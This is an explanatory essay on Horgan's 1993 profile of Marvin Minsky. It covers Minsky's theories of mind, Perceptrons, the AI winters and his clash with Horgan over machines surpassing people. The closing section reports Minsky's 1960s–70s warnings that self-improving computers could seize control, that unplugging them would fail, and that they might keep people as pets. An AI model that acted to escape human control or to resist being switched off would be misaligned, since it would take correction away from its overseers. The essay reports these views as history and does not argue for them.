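# John Horgan's 1993 Scientific American Profile of Marvin Minsky

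## What was the 1993 profile, and who were the two men?

In November 1993 the popular science monthly Scientific American published a profile of Marvin Minsky by John Horgan, a staff writer at the magazine. Minsky was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a founder of artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to build machines that can do things that require intelligence in people. Horgan had visited him at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in May.

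They talked about how minds work, whether a computer can be conscious, and what scientists will have left to do once machines are smarter than they are. When Horgan remarked on the last subject that science done by machines would not be human science, Minsky called him a racist. Horgan reworked the profile for his first book, *The End of Science* (1996), and was still revising it thirty years later. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan (2026) explained that the current "brouhaha" over AI kept reminding him of Minsky.

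"Profile: Marvin L. Minsky: The Mastermind of Artificial Intelligence" appeared in volume 269, number 5 of the magazine. In its contents list, Scientific American (1993) put the profile among the departments, its regular short columns, separate from that month's features on free trade and ancient DNA. The profile was probably about two pages long.

The usual citation puts the profile on pages 14–15, which is probably a mistake. The article's digital identifier (DOI) ends in "1193-35", which gives the month, the year and then a number that in this magazine's identifiers is normally the opening page. A comparable column by Horgan, Scientific American's *Questioning the It from Bit* (1991), ran on pages 36 and 38, so page 35 is about where a reader would expect the profile. The online contents list has no page numbers to check this against.

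### Minsky's work up to 1993

Minsky began by working on neural networks, though he later criticized them. A neural network is a set of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, whose connections change with experience. In 1951, as a graduate student, he built an electromechanical one called SNARC, with about forty connections. Each connection passed a signal on with some probability. When the machine did what its operator wanted, the operator rewarded it, which made the connections that had just carried a signal more likely to carry one the next time. Many histories describe SNARC as the first artificial neural network. Minsky's 1954 doctoral thesis at Princeton was about the theory of such systems and their use as models of the brain.

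He joined the MIT faculty in 1958 and, with John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", set up the research group that became the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Biographers disagree on the dates. The Franklin Institute's *Marvin Minsky* dates the laboratory from 1959 and has him co-directing it until 1974, while the IEEE Computer Society's *Marvin Lee Minsky* has him directing an AI group from 1968 to 1970 and the laboratory proper from 1970 to 1972. The difference may only reflect whether the early group counts as the laboratory. By either account, he had not run the laboratory for about two decades when Horgan visited, and he had been a professor of media arts and sciences since 1990. This makes one of his ruder remarks that day easier to understand. According to Horgan's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, Minsky said inside the laboratory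 that he did not consider it "a serious research institution at the moment".

His most disputed work is *Perceptrons* (1969), which he wrote with the mathematician Seymour Papert. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, which in its first form consisted of photocells and random wiring and could learn to recognize shapes such as letters. According to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), the New York Times reported in 1958 that the US Navy expected the device to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

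Minsky and Papert asked what such a device could compute at all. In its simplest form a perceptron multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$\sum_i w_i x_i > \theta$$

The perceptron learns by adjusting its weights after each wrong answer. Suppose there are two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and the perceptron should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. Either input alone must be enough for a "yes", so $w_1 > \theta$ and $w_2 > \theta$. The answer must be "no" when both inputs are 0, so $\theta \geq 0$. But then $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta \geq \theta$, so the perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are 1. Training cannot fix this, because the right weights do not exist. Minsky and Papert proved more general results of this kind, for instance about the difficulty of telling whether a figure is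 all in one piece. Adding a layer of units between input and output solves the two-input problem, but in 1969 researchers had no widely known method for training a network with such layers.

People dispute the effect *Perceptrons* had on the field, but not its mathematics. Some hold that the book scared researchers and funders away from neural networks for more than a decade. *A brief history of AI* (2021) lists Minsky's result as one of three causes of the first AI winter, a period when disappointment with AI reduced its funding and damaged its reputation. It also describes the government reports of the time as aimed mainly at neural networks. That looks wrong for the best known of them, which the mathematician James Lighthill wrote for the British government in 1973. Lighthill mainly criticized robots, and general problem-solving programs that broke down as the number of possibilities grew.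 Mitchell discusses *Perceptrons* alongside the Lighthill report and a similarly negative American one, and says the two reports triggered the funding cuts. The book probably did hurt research on neural networks, which was a small field. But it cannot explain much of a slump that also hit the symbolic programs Minsky's own laboratory was known for, which were built on logic and explicit rules.

Minsky won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in the same year that *Perceptrons* was published. In the following decade he proposed "frames", a way of storing knowledge as ready-made outlines of familiar situations, with blanks for the details. A frame for a child's birthday party would have places for the cake, the guests and the presents, and a program could assume there was a cake unless told otherwise. Minsky's publication list at MIT also includes papers on subjects far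 from engineering. A 1980 paper on jokes connects Freud's theory of unconscious censors with the trouble that exceptions cause for logic, and a 1981 paper is about why people enjoy classical music. Both subjects came up again with Horgan. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky drew his ideas together into a theory that intelligence arises from many simple processes, none of them intelligent.

By the time Horgan visited Minsky, people had come to doubt the field of AI, but nobody doubted Minsky's importance. According to a 1995 biography from the IEEE Computer Society, he had probably influenced the development of AI's concepts more than any other single person.

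### Horgan in 1993

Horgan earned a degree in English at Columbia University in 1982 and one in journalism the year after. He then wrote for IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for electrical engineers, before joining Scientific American in 1986. He stayed until 1997, when he lost the job in a dispute over *The End of Science*. He regularly wrote profiles of eminent scientists for the magazine. The 1991 column on pages 36 and 38 was his profile of the physicist John Wheeler.

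In *John Horgan*, a page from the Stevens Institute of Technology, where he later taught, Horgan describes the limits of science as a lifelong interest and the main theme of most of his books. *The End of Science*, published three years after he met Minsky, takes the theme furthest. It argues that science has already made its greatest discoveries about nature, and that much of what remains is either detail or speculation that nobody can test. Horgan was plainly working towards this thesis in 1993, when he also published "The Death of Proof", which argued that computers and sheer complexity were eroding the traditional mathematical proof. Mathematicians objected loudly, and years later Scientific American ran a follow-up headlined "Okay, Maybe Proofs Aren't Dying After All". When Horgan asked Minsky what frontiers would remain once scientists had a final theory of the mind, he was asking about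 his own thesis. Minsky growled, "Why are you asking me this question?"

Horgan had also seen AI oversold first-hand. In a 2020 column that Mind Matters quotes, he recalled helping with a 1984 special issue of IEEE Spectrum on how AI would transform the world. In one article he edited, the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that programs would soon replace doctors, lawyers, financial specialists and other professionals.

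### Why AI's standing was low

Before the interview, colleagues advised Horgan not to ask too bluntly about "the falling fortunes of artificial intelligence" if he did not want Minsky to cut the conversation short. The field had by then risen and fallen twice, and Minsky had a part in both cycles.

In 1967 Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline was between 1992 and 1997. When Horgan profiled him in 1993, 26 years after the prediction, the problem was clearly not substantially solved.

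Mitchell also quotes similar predictions by two of Minsky's contemporaries. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, said in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Claude Shannon, the creator of information theory, said in 1961 that he expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Minsky changed his mind before his own prediction came due. American Heritage (2001) reports that by 1982 he was calling the AI problem "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken". Mitchell sums up his explanation in Minsky's own phrase, "easy things are hard". People see, talk and cross a crowded street without effort, so they don't notice how much their brains are doing, and the early researchers badly underestimated how hard it would be to get a machine to do the same.

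The forecasts of the 1960s gave way to the first AI winter in the 1970s. Funding returned in the early 1980s, mostly because of expert systems, which are programs built from specialists' rules. A programmer interviews a doctor, for example, and writes down what the doctor knows as statements of the form "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis". The program then takes the facts of a case, finds the rules whose conditions they meet, adds the conclusions to its stock of facts, and repeats until it reaches a diagnosis. This can work well within a narrow field, and companies saw that they could sell it. Johnson (1984), in *Machinery of the Mind*, describes the 1984 convention of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where Teknowledge and IntelliCorp showed their products in the exhibition hall. Japan also put a huge sum into its "Fifth Generation" computing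 project, and the United States responded with a Strategic Computing Initiative.

Minsky's work had contributed to this boom. His frames belong to the same line of ideas as "knowledge engineering", which meant putting what experts know into a form that a program can use. But the systems turned out to be brittle, failing when a case differed from what their builders had foreseen. Mitchell traces this to a lack of common sense. Experts rely on a great deal of knowledge that they never think to mention, so it never gets into the rules. If a typing error makes a patient 200 years old, a medical program of this sort may carry on as usual unless somebody wrote a rule about it. The Japanese and American government projects ran into much the same problem. Neural networks, which had made a comeback in the 1980s, worked on simple examples but could not yet scale up to hard ones.

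The second AI winter had arrived by the end of the decade. In his column, Horgan dates its start to 1984, which seems too early given what was on show at that year's convention. The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that year of a coming "AI Winter", in which startups would fail and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects, and Mitchell dates the actual winter to about five years later. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

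The renaming that McDermott foresaw was under way in the 1990s. Machine learning, the design of programs that make predictions from data, was growing fast, and its practitioners took care to keep their distance from AI. So "falling fortunes" fairly described AI's name and the hope for a general thinking machine, but was less fair to the research that later revived both. Neural networks with many layers took off around 2010, once researchers had far more data, faster chips and better training methods, and have driven the major advances since. These networks descend from the kind of machine whose simplest form Minsky and Papert had criticized in 1969.

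Horgan rewrote his 1993 account of the visit for *The End of Science* in 1996, posted an edited version of the book's text after Minsky died in January 2016, and posted a further revision in January 2026. A chapter of his online book *My Quantum Experiment*, which Scientific American dates to 2023, also discusses Minsky's ideas. Quotations from the conversation here follow the 2016 text, which is fuller than the 2026 revision and closer to the book, except where the revision adds something. They may therefore differ from the 1993 wording.

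## What did Minsky tell Horgan about how minds work?

Minsky told Horgan that the brain has "many layers of networks of learning machines", and each evolved to correct the faults of others or to adapt them to the problems of thinking. He therefore thought it hopeless to look for a few axioms of the mind. Much of what he said that day about AI, pleasure and music follows from this view, which he had published seven years earlier.

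### The society of mind

In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) called the simple processes that make up a mind "agents". His main example of how they work together is a child building a tower of blocks.

An agent called Builder is in charge, but it only switches on three other agents. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts a new block on it, and End decides whether it is high enough. Adding a block is too big a job for one agent, so Add switches on Find, which locates a block; Get, which picks it up; and Put, which sets it on top. These depend in turn on agents for seeing, moving the arm, grasping and letting go.

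None of these agents knows what a tower is. In *The World of Blocks*, the part of the book that works through the example, Minsky's rule for keeping it that way is to replace any agent that has to do something complicated with a group of agents that do simpler things. Otherwise the theory would resemble the famous nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a man hidden inside. The knowledge of how to build lies in how the agents are connected. Minsky calls Builder an "agency" when he means the whole group, which does seem to know its job, and an "agent" when he means the single part, which is only a few switches. Similarly, a driver treats a steering wheel as an agency that turns the car, while a mechanic sees one part that turns a shaft that turns a gear.

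The rule is hard to follow. Find must not pick a block that is already holding up the tower, so it needs some grasp of what the tower is for. Minsky admitted that this calls for a theory of what it means to understand something, and another of how a machine can have a goal. Until somebody can break Find down too, the example only suggests how mindless parts might add up to a skill. Minsky was relaxed about such gaps, and said in an interview on the website organism.earth that the book had a little theory on each of its 300 pages and that he didn't really care if 250 of them were wrong. This makes the society of mind very hard to refute, because an experiment could disprove the theory on any one page without disproving the general idea.

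### Methods that often fail

The theory grew partly out of a project Minsky and Papert started in the 1960s to build robots with eyes and hands, which Minsky (1996) recalled in *Smart Machines*. One researcher tried to make the computer recognize objects by their edges, but this failed when an edge was faint, hidden, or only a decoration painted on the surface. Another tried to pick out surfaces by texture and shading, which worked only sometimes. They concluded that no single method would ever be good enough, so they combined several. The combination worked better, but by Minsky's account neither that robot nor its descendants were ever really reliable.

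In another example Minsky gave Horgan, someone whose television doesn't work first treats this as a physical problem and checks the settings and the plug. (In his 2026 revision, Horgan adds that you might slap it.) If that fails, the person has the social problem of finding a quick, cheap repairman. Minsky said the brain has more or less worked out how to organize different methods when "the individual methods fail pretty often", a lesson he said AI researchers would not learn.

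Having several methods is attractive because they rarely all fail at once. If each of five methods fails 40 percent of the time, and they fail independently, all five fail together only about 1 percent of the time ($0.4^5 \approx 0.01$). But the methods have to fail for different reasons, and the person has to notice when one has failed. The television example meets both conditions easily, since a repairman can fix faults that have nothing to do with the plug, and a blank screen is hard to miss. Failure can be harder to notice in medicine, where a wrong diagnosis may look exactly like a right one.

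On the second difficulty, Minsky held that people learn when each method is likely to fail, and that parts of the brain specialize in blocking methods that have gone wrong before. He credited this idea to Freud, who wrote about mental "censors" that keep people from doing what they have learned to avoid. So he was probably serious when he told Horgan that Freud had the best theories of the mind "next to mine".

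### Physics envy and the investment principle

Minsky said AI had not fulfilled its promise because its researchers suffered from "physics envy", the wish to explain the mind by a few simple laws, as physics explains matter. But the words Horgan quotes are about a slightly different complaint, that researchers were "defining smaller and smaller subspecialties" and were not open to doing things another way. The two complaints fit together, since someone who believes in one best method may well spend a career perfecting it.

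He gave fuller arguments elsewhere, aimed at psychologists. In *Smart Machines* he points out that the index of any large neuroscience textbook lists hundreds of parts of the brain, and asks why the brain would need so many if a few principles were enough. Evolution cannot redesign an old part that everything else depends on, so it adds patches, and then patches for the patches. In *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, a talk published on the website Edge, Minsky (1998) adds that if a few concise statements could explain knowledge, our ancestors would have discovered relativity when they were still like worms.

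The argument from brain anatomy is a good argument against a short description of the finished brain, but it doesn't rule out a short recipe for producing one. Evolution is such a recipe (copy with variations, keep what survives), and it produced all those hundreds of parts. The worm argument is weaker, because a worm with a few hundred nerve cells might have the right principle but far too small a brain to make use of it.

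Minsky also blamed the troubles of AI, and of science in general, on what he called the investment principle. Horgan defines this as people's tendency to keep doing what they have learned to do well instead of seeking new solutions. The term comes from *The Investment Principle*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, where Minsky writes that our oldest ideas have "unfair advantages over those that come later". The earlier people learn a skill, the more ways they learn to use it, and any new idea has to compete with all of them. For example, a good pianist who takes up the organ will start by playing it like a piano, because at first that works better than starting afresh. The pianist then patches each flaw as it appears, and may never learn the technique that would have been better in the long run.

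Minsky finds the same pattern in evolution. The genetic code has hardly changed in a billion years, though he doubts that it is especially efficient or reliable. So many structures depend on it that changing one detail would garble too many proteins for any cell to survive.

Horgan's definition, which he later used for his own purposes, describes the behaviour correctly but omits its cause. In the book, Minsky does not present the principle mainly as a human failing, and he says there is nothing inherently wrong with using what you already know. As a diagnosis of AI, the principle is plausible but hard to test, because until the results come in, a researcher who keeps an old method out of habit looks the same as one who keeps it because it is right.

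Minsky disliked single-mindedness in his private life too. He told Horgan that if you like something very much, you should regard it as "a kind of brain cancer", because a small part of your mind has found out how to turn off everything else. A former associate had warned Horgan that Minsky liked to make outrageous statements, but Minsky seems to have meant this one. Years later he told Discover that pleasure is machinery for turning off parts of the brain, and that people become addicted when they gain control of it. He thought football fans were doing much the same. He also believed that people like music because it suppresses thought, and he tried to resist his own urge to compose.

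This is a reasonable account of addiction. But concentration also means turning off the rest of the mind for a while. In the same interview, Minsky guessed that pleasure mainly serves to protect fresh memories of what a person is trying to learn. If so, the brain is often working properly when a person strongly likes something.

### Consciousness as record-keeping

Minsky called consciousness a "trivial" issue and said he had solved it. His argument goes roughly like this:

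1. Consciousness is a kind of short-term memory, a record of recent mental activity.
2. A mind with fuller records of its own activity is therefore more conscious.
3. Programs in LISP, a programming language long popular in AI, can keep fuller records of their steps than people can.
4. So those programs are more conscious than people.

The third premise is true. Suppose a LISP program computes 3 × 2 × 1 with tracing turned on. It prints that it needed the answer for 3, which required the answer for 2, which required the answer for 1, and that the results 1, 2 and 6 then came back in order. A person who recognizes a friend's face cannot list any steps. Minsky had made the comparison before. Ireson-Paine's *Consciousness is not a Window* quotes a conversation with the writer Stewart Brand in which Minsky likened consciousness to a debugging trace, the list of steps that a programmer reads to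 find a mistake.

In the 1998 talk, he defended the first premise by pointing out that asking whether you are conscious of what you just did is almost the same as asking whether you remember doing it. A record of recent activity also matters to a mind with many unreliable methods, because without one it would keep trying the method that just failed.

The obvious objection is that storing a record is different from having an experience. An aircraft's flight recorder stores a great deal about what the aircraft has just done, and presumably feels nothing. McDermott's *A Computational Theory of Consciousness* distinguishes several meanings of "consciousness", including the ability to report what is going on in your mind and "phenomenal" consciousness, which is what it feels like to see red or to be in pain. McDermott notes that many people think AI could succeed completely without explaining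 the phenomenal kind. Minsky's argument works fairly well for the ability to report, but it needs another premise before it applies to feeling.

Minsky replied in the 1998 talk that there is no single thing left over to explain. He called "consciousness" a suitcase word, into which people have packed perhaps 40 or 50 different mechanisms. In his example of pain, when something pinches your toe, getting rid of the pinch becomes your top goal, long-range plans become hard to follow, and you worry about the work you aren't doing. In his view, the hurting consists of those changes, with no further essence behind them. Some philosophers think a machine could be physically just like a person but have no feelings. Minsky answered that this is possible only if feelings are something other than brain processes, which is what those philosophers were trying to prove.

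Minsky was right that failing to imagine an explanation doesn't show that there isn't one. But he assumed that nothing would remain to be explained once scientists understood all the mechanisms, and his opponents deny this.

The reply also weakens the argument Minsky gave Horgan. If consciousness is 40 or 50 things, it is more than short-term memory, and a program that keeps better records is ahead of people in only one respect out of dozens. Minsky came close to conceding this in the talk, where he said that some programs already keep better records than people but don't yet have good enough ways to use them. In *Consciousness*, a draft book chapter, Minsky (2005) has an imaginary computer boast that it can store snapshots of its entire state, then admit that they add little to its intelligence and that it looks at them only in emergencies. Minsky also never measured the number of mechanisms.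 He told the Academy of Achievement that there were about 20, and Discover that there were possibly 16.

The issue has not turned out to be trivial. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel begins *AI and Consciousness* (2026) by suggesting that AI systems might be as richly conscious as people within five to thirty years, and that even the experts do not know whether they will be.

### Two tests for a theory of mind

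Minsky had no patience with people who thought that science could never explain the mind. He told Horgan that people had said the same about life before Pasteur. But he expected the final theory to be extremely complex, and asked Horgan to consider how long it would take to describe every component of a car. He proposed two ways to check the theory.

One way to test the theory, Minsky said, was to build a machine on its principles that would "start as a baby and grow up by seeing movies and playing with ...", and see whether it developed as a person does. The other was to scan living brains. With a resolution of one angstrom, about the width of an atom, scientists could watch every neuron in someone's brain for 1,000 years, until they knew exactly what happens whenever that person says "blue". Later generations would keep checking, and if nothing went wrong, the question would be settled.

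Raising a machine from infancy would show that the theory is enough to make a mind, though the machine might get there by a different route from a child. The scans would show whether people really work that way. Even then, a perfect record of what happens in the brain before the word "blue" is only a correlation, and somebody would still have to say why it holds. A theory that passed both tests would be hard to doubt. (One angstrom is far more than the job requires, since the body of a typical neuron is roughly 100,000 times wider.)

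Neither test was practical in 1993. Minsky told Discover that his fallback was simulation, which meant running a theory on a computer when it was too complicated for mathematics to predict its consequences. He complained that researchers often kept quiet about what their simulations had failed to do. But he had not simulated his own theory in full. He told the magazine that he could build the machine described in his later book, *The Emotion Machine*, in three to five years if he could get five good programmers.

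### The diagnosis and AI in 2026

Minsky's diagnosis implied that research built on a few simple methods would stall. He later told Discover that neural networks and statistical inference were among the approaches making little progress "because they're fairly simple". In the 2005 draft he granted that neural networks were good at recognizing patterns, but argued that they could not do more reflective work because they store what they learn as numbers that other parts of a mind can hardly use.

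This forecast was wrong. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous amount of writing. Developers then improve it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good answers. These few general methods have produced systems that do mathematics, write software and catch mistakes in their own reasoning, which is the reflective work that Minsky thought networks could not do. The investment principle was also a poor guide, because the researchers who stuck with neural networks through decades of discouragement seemed to fit it perfectly and turned out to be right.

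His description of the finished product has held up much better. Training, like evolution, is a simple process that has produced a very complicated result. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion adjustable numbers, and nobody can sum up what they do in a few laws.

Developers also combine language models into teams. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) credits Minsky's society of mind with inspiring such systems, in which one agent might set the requirements for a program and another write it. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), each agent has a fixed bid, a store of wealth and a condition that determines when it may act, and the team's coordination emerges from the agents' economic dealings.

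The resemblance to Minsky's theory is loose, though. All the agents in *Economy of Minds* are the same language model with different instructions. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes the agents in today's teams as "genuine reasoners" and treats this as a revival of Minsky's vision. But by Minsky's own rule, a team of intelligent agents cannot explain where intelligence comes from, even if it works very well, because its members are already intelligent. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) draws a somewhat closer parallel between Minsky's theory and the separate parts, such as memories and a decision loop, that developers build around a single model.

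Better evidence comes from inside individual models. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) cite Minsky in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, a study of models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems to two of these reasoning models and four ordinary ones. Another language model read the chains of thought and marked signs of conversation, such as posing a question and answering it. DeepSeek-R1 posed and answered questions about 35 percentage points more often than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, and changed perspective about 21 points more often, even after the researchers allowed for the length of the chains. In R1's work on one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five distinct voices, including a sceptical checker.

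To test whether the conversation helps or is just a way of writing, the researchers experimented on a smaller model derived from R1. They found a pattern in its internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 number puzzles. In each puzzle, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. But the researchers had picked this pattern by hand. When they chose patterns at random, conversational patterns beat non-conversational ones by only about 4 percentage points, so conversation in general seems to help much less than the doubling suggests.

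Kim and colleagues also trained a small model on these puzzles, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent in 250 steps. Its output also came to include more questions and more contradictions of its own earlier statements, although the reward did not depend on either. Models first trained on example dialogues improved faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems, reaching 38 percent accuracy after 40 steps, compared with 28 percent. A model with neither kind of initial training eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained one. These models had only about 3 billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so much larger models may learn differently.

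Each voice can argue in full sentences and a single network produces them all, so they are not agents in Minsky's sense. But a model that tries one approach, detects that it has failed and switches to another is doing what Minsky described to Horgan in his example of the broken television. He expected that programmers would have to design that kind of organization, whereas a good part of it emerged here from a simple reward for correct answers.

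## What did Minsky say about machines that surpass people, and how did Horgan object?

If scientists ever confirmed a final theory of the mind, Horgan asked, what would be left for them to explore? Minsky bristled. He called the worry that scientists will run out of things to do "pitiful", and said there was plenty to do. People may be close to their limits as scientists, he went on, but they will soon create much smarter machines that can continue the work. (Horgan gives this last step in his own words, without quotation marks.)

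Horgan said that this would be machine science, not human science.

Minsky replied, "You're a racist, in other words." Horgan looked for irony in Minsky's face and found none. Minsky added that the important thing is to grow, "not to remain in our own present stupid state". He said that people are just "dressed up chimpanzees" and that their task is to create beings smarter than themselves.

The former associate who had warned Horgan about Minsky's outrageous remarks also advised him to ask Minsky whether he meant them, and to use only what he said three times. In Horgan's account, Minsky says "racist" once. He may have said it in anger, but he seriously held the view behind it, since he argued for it in print the following year.

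### Two questions in one quarrel

Minsky and Horgan were mostly addressing different questions. Minsky's was whether discovery will continue, and Horgan's was whether it matters that people take part in it, or at least understand it.

Minsky was right about the first question. A complete theory of the human mind would leave most of mathematics and chemistry untouched, and the limits of the human brain do not limit what there is to discover. Horgan also asked what would interest such machines. Minsky suggested, half-heartedly in Horgan's view, that they could study their own minds, which would keep changing. This answer is better than Horgan makes it sound, because each time a mind redesigned itself there would be a new mind to explain, and no theory of mind would stay final for long.

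Horgan's case is much stronger on the second question. People do science partly because they want to know things. If a machine found a theory that no person could follow, its success wouldn't satisfy that desire, and people would be in roughly the position of a dog that lives with a physicist. Horgan could object to this without claiming that machines would be bad at science or that they deserve less respect than people. He was talking about what people stand to lose, so it was unfair to call what he said "racist".

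Minsky could reply that most people already take no part in science. Nearly everyone who enjoys knowing that the universe is expanding learned it from strangers and could not check the calculations. And if machines can understand and be curious, their understanding is worth something too. Saying that science is over because no human understands it starts to sound like prejudice. But this reply works only if machines have something like curiosity. Minsky took that for granted because he thought he had already solved consciousness. If he was wrong, machines might make many discoveries that nobody would enjoy.

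People can understand a discovery they had no part in, as a student who works through Einstein's papers understands relativity. If machines made all the discoveries and explained them well, people would lose only the chance to take part in making them.

### "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?"

Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, an article for the October issue of Scientific American, gave the full argument that Horgan had heard in fragments. (The quotations here follow the lightly revised text on his MIT page.)

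He began with human limits. He saw no sign that people are getting smarter, and asked whether Einstein was a better scientist than Newton or Archimedes. Even the best prodigies, he wrote, learn no more than twice as quickly as everyone else. For a number he turned to Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who had reviewed many experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and later took tests of what they remembered. In none of them did people learn and retain more than about two bits per second for any extended period. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) Someone who kept this up for twelve hours a day, which is 43,200 seconds, for 100 years would learn

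$$2 \times 43{,}200 \times 365 \times 100 \approx 3.15 \text{ billion bits.}$$

That is about 400 megabytes, less than a compact disc could hold in 1994. The complete works of Shakespeare come to about 130 million bits, so memorizing them would take 65 million seconds, or a little over four years of twelve-hour days.

Minsky admitted that these experiments don't much resemble real life, and that nobody had a well-founded estimate for skills such as painting or skiing. By his own figures, the brain has about a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, or roughly 30,000 for every bit in Landauer's total. Tests of what people can reproduce on demand may therefore miss most of what a brain stores. The limit also applies to one person, while the work of science is spread across thousands of people and their libraries. It matters most when one person has to hold all the parts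 of an idea in mind at once. Minsky may have meant such ideas when he wrote of "larger ideas" beyond our grasp.

Minsky's remedy was to extend the brain and then replace it. Engineers might start by running millions of microscopic electrodes into the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two halves, and attaching new accessories there. Eventually they would find ways to replace every part. Minsky thought a copy would only need to reproduce each part's important effects on the other parts, because each system in the body has evolved to ignore most of what happens inside the smaller systems it depends on.

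He relied on nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, for the manufacturing. A million construction machines that each made a thousand parts per second could produce a trillion parts in about 17 minutes, and a hundred trillion synapses in a little over a day. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody had built such machines, and the calculation leaves out the harder job of finding out what each part of a particular brain does. The resulting mind would think a million times faster than ours, so half a minute would seem to it about as long as a year.

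Minsky also answered Horgan's objection in the article, though without mentioning him. He thought it made little sense to talk of "us" and "them", and preferred to follow the roboticist Hans Moravec in calling future machines our "mind-children". He concluded that robots will inherit the earth, "but they will be our children".

This answer is stronger if people turn themselves into machines one part at a time, because they would then take part in whatever science follows, and Horgan would have little left to object to. If engineers build the machines separately, "children" is only a metaphor. Parents can be proud of a daughter's work in physics without understanding it, but human children also inherit much of their parents' nature without anyone having to arrange it. Minsky saw that mind-children would not inherit ours in this way, and he raised but did not answer the questions of what they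 should know, how many of them people should produce, and who should decide what they are like.

When Minsky tried out the ideas in his article on several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough. They asked whether living for five hundred years wouldn't be boring. His scientist friends, by contrast, told him they had so many problems to solve that they could use many centuries.

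### Backup copies and Yo-Yo Ma

Minsky spoke more enthusiastically to Horgan about mind uploading, the proposed copying of a person's mind into a computer. He said it would let him try things he considered too dangerous, such as taking LSD or converting to a religion. He said religious experience can destroy your brain quickly, and added, "But if I had a backup copy..."

The backup is less useful than it sounds. If the experience went badly and someone restored the copy, the restored Minsky would be safe but still wouldn't know what LSD is like, because the copy was made before he took it. And if the experience had converted him, he might object strongly to being replaced by his earlier, atheist self.

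Minsky also wanted to know what the cellist Yo-Yo Ma feels when he plays a concerto. To Horgan's surprise, Minsky doubted this was possible. He explained that he would need all of Ma's memories, and that he would then have become Ma and would no longer be Minsky.

This follows fairly directly from Minsky's theory of the mind. In the 1994 article he wrote that the meaning of anything to us depends on how we have connected it to everything else we know. Ma connects a phrase in a cello concerto to decades of practice and performance, so it cannot mean quite the same to anyone without them. Minsky also wrote that you can't exchange your brain for another and remain the same person, because you would lose the knowledge and processes that make up your identity.

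The argument rules out only a perfect match. Another professional cellist presumably comes much closer to Ma's experience than Minsky could. Minsky's article proposes a compromise: reviewing two people's minds and compiling a merged one. The merged mind would be neither Minsky nor Ma, but it might remember having been each of them.

Horgan drew a much larger conclusion. In the 2016 text, he called this an extraordinary admission because it implied that the essence of each individual "might be irreducible and unknowable". In the January 2026 revision, he dropped the "might" and widened the claim from individuals to minds in general. He wrote that minds "finally, are irreducible and unknowable".

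This doesn't follow in either version, because explaining an experience is different from having it. A doctor can explain a fever without running one, and a complete theory of how Ma's brain produces his feelings would not give the theorist those feelings. The argument would also apply to a single person's life. At 65, Minsky could not feel exactly what he had felt at the piano as a child prodigy without losing his memories of the years between, yet nobody would conclude that his childhood mind was beyond explanation.

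If anything, Minsky's argument is close to reductionism, the view that a thing is fully explained by its parts and the laws they obey. It depends on the assumption that anyone who had all of Ma's memories would be Ma. Someone who believed in an irreducible essence would expect a copy of the memories to leave that essence out.

Horgan could still make a narrower claim. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that a full physical description of a bat would not tell us what it is like to be one. If knowing what an experience is like counts as knowledge, outsiders lack some knowledge of Ma's mind and perhaps always will. But this claim needs its own argument. Minsky did not concede it; he said only that one person can't become another and stay himself.

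### Could people control such machines?

Neither of Horgan's online versions covers whether people could control machines smarter than themselves. Minsky had written and talked about this for decades, and he took inconsistent positions.

In September 1966 Minsky wrote in Scientific American that a program could try to improve itself if it had a model of its own workings. Once programs could really do this, "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin. The magazine excerpted the article fifty years later in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. He left open whether people could control such machines, or would even want to. In a longer quotation in *The Mind of the Machine*, he also called it unreasonable to think that machines would become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop.

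He was blunter in Life magazine four years later, at least as Darrach (1970) quoted him in *Shaky, the first electronic person*. He said that once computers got control, people might never get it back, and "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Unplugging them would not solve the problem, because switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defence would be like cutting off its food supply. According to Darrach, Minsky and Papert believed that people had to solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of such systems. The article also reports that Minsky predicted a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. He later complained that Darrach had misquoted him, so the 1966 article, which he wrote himself, is better evidence of what he thought.

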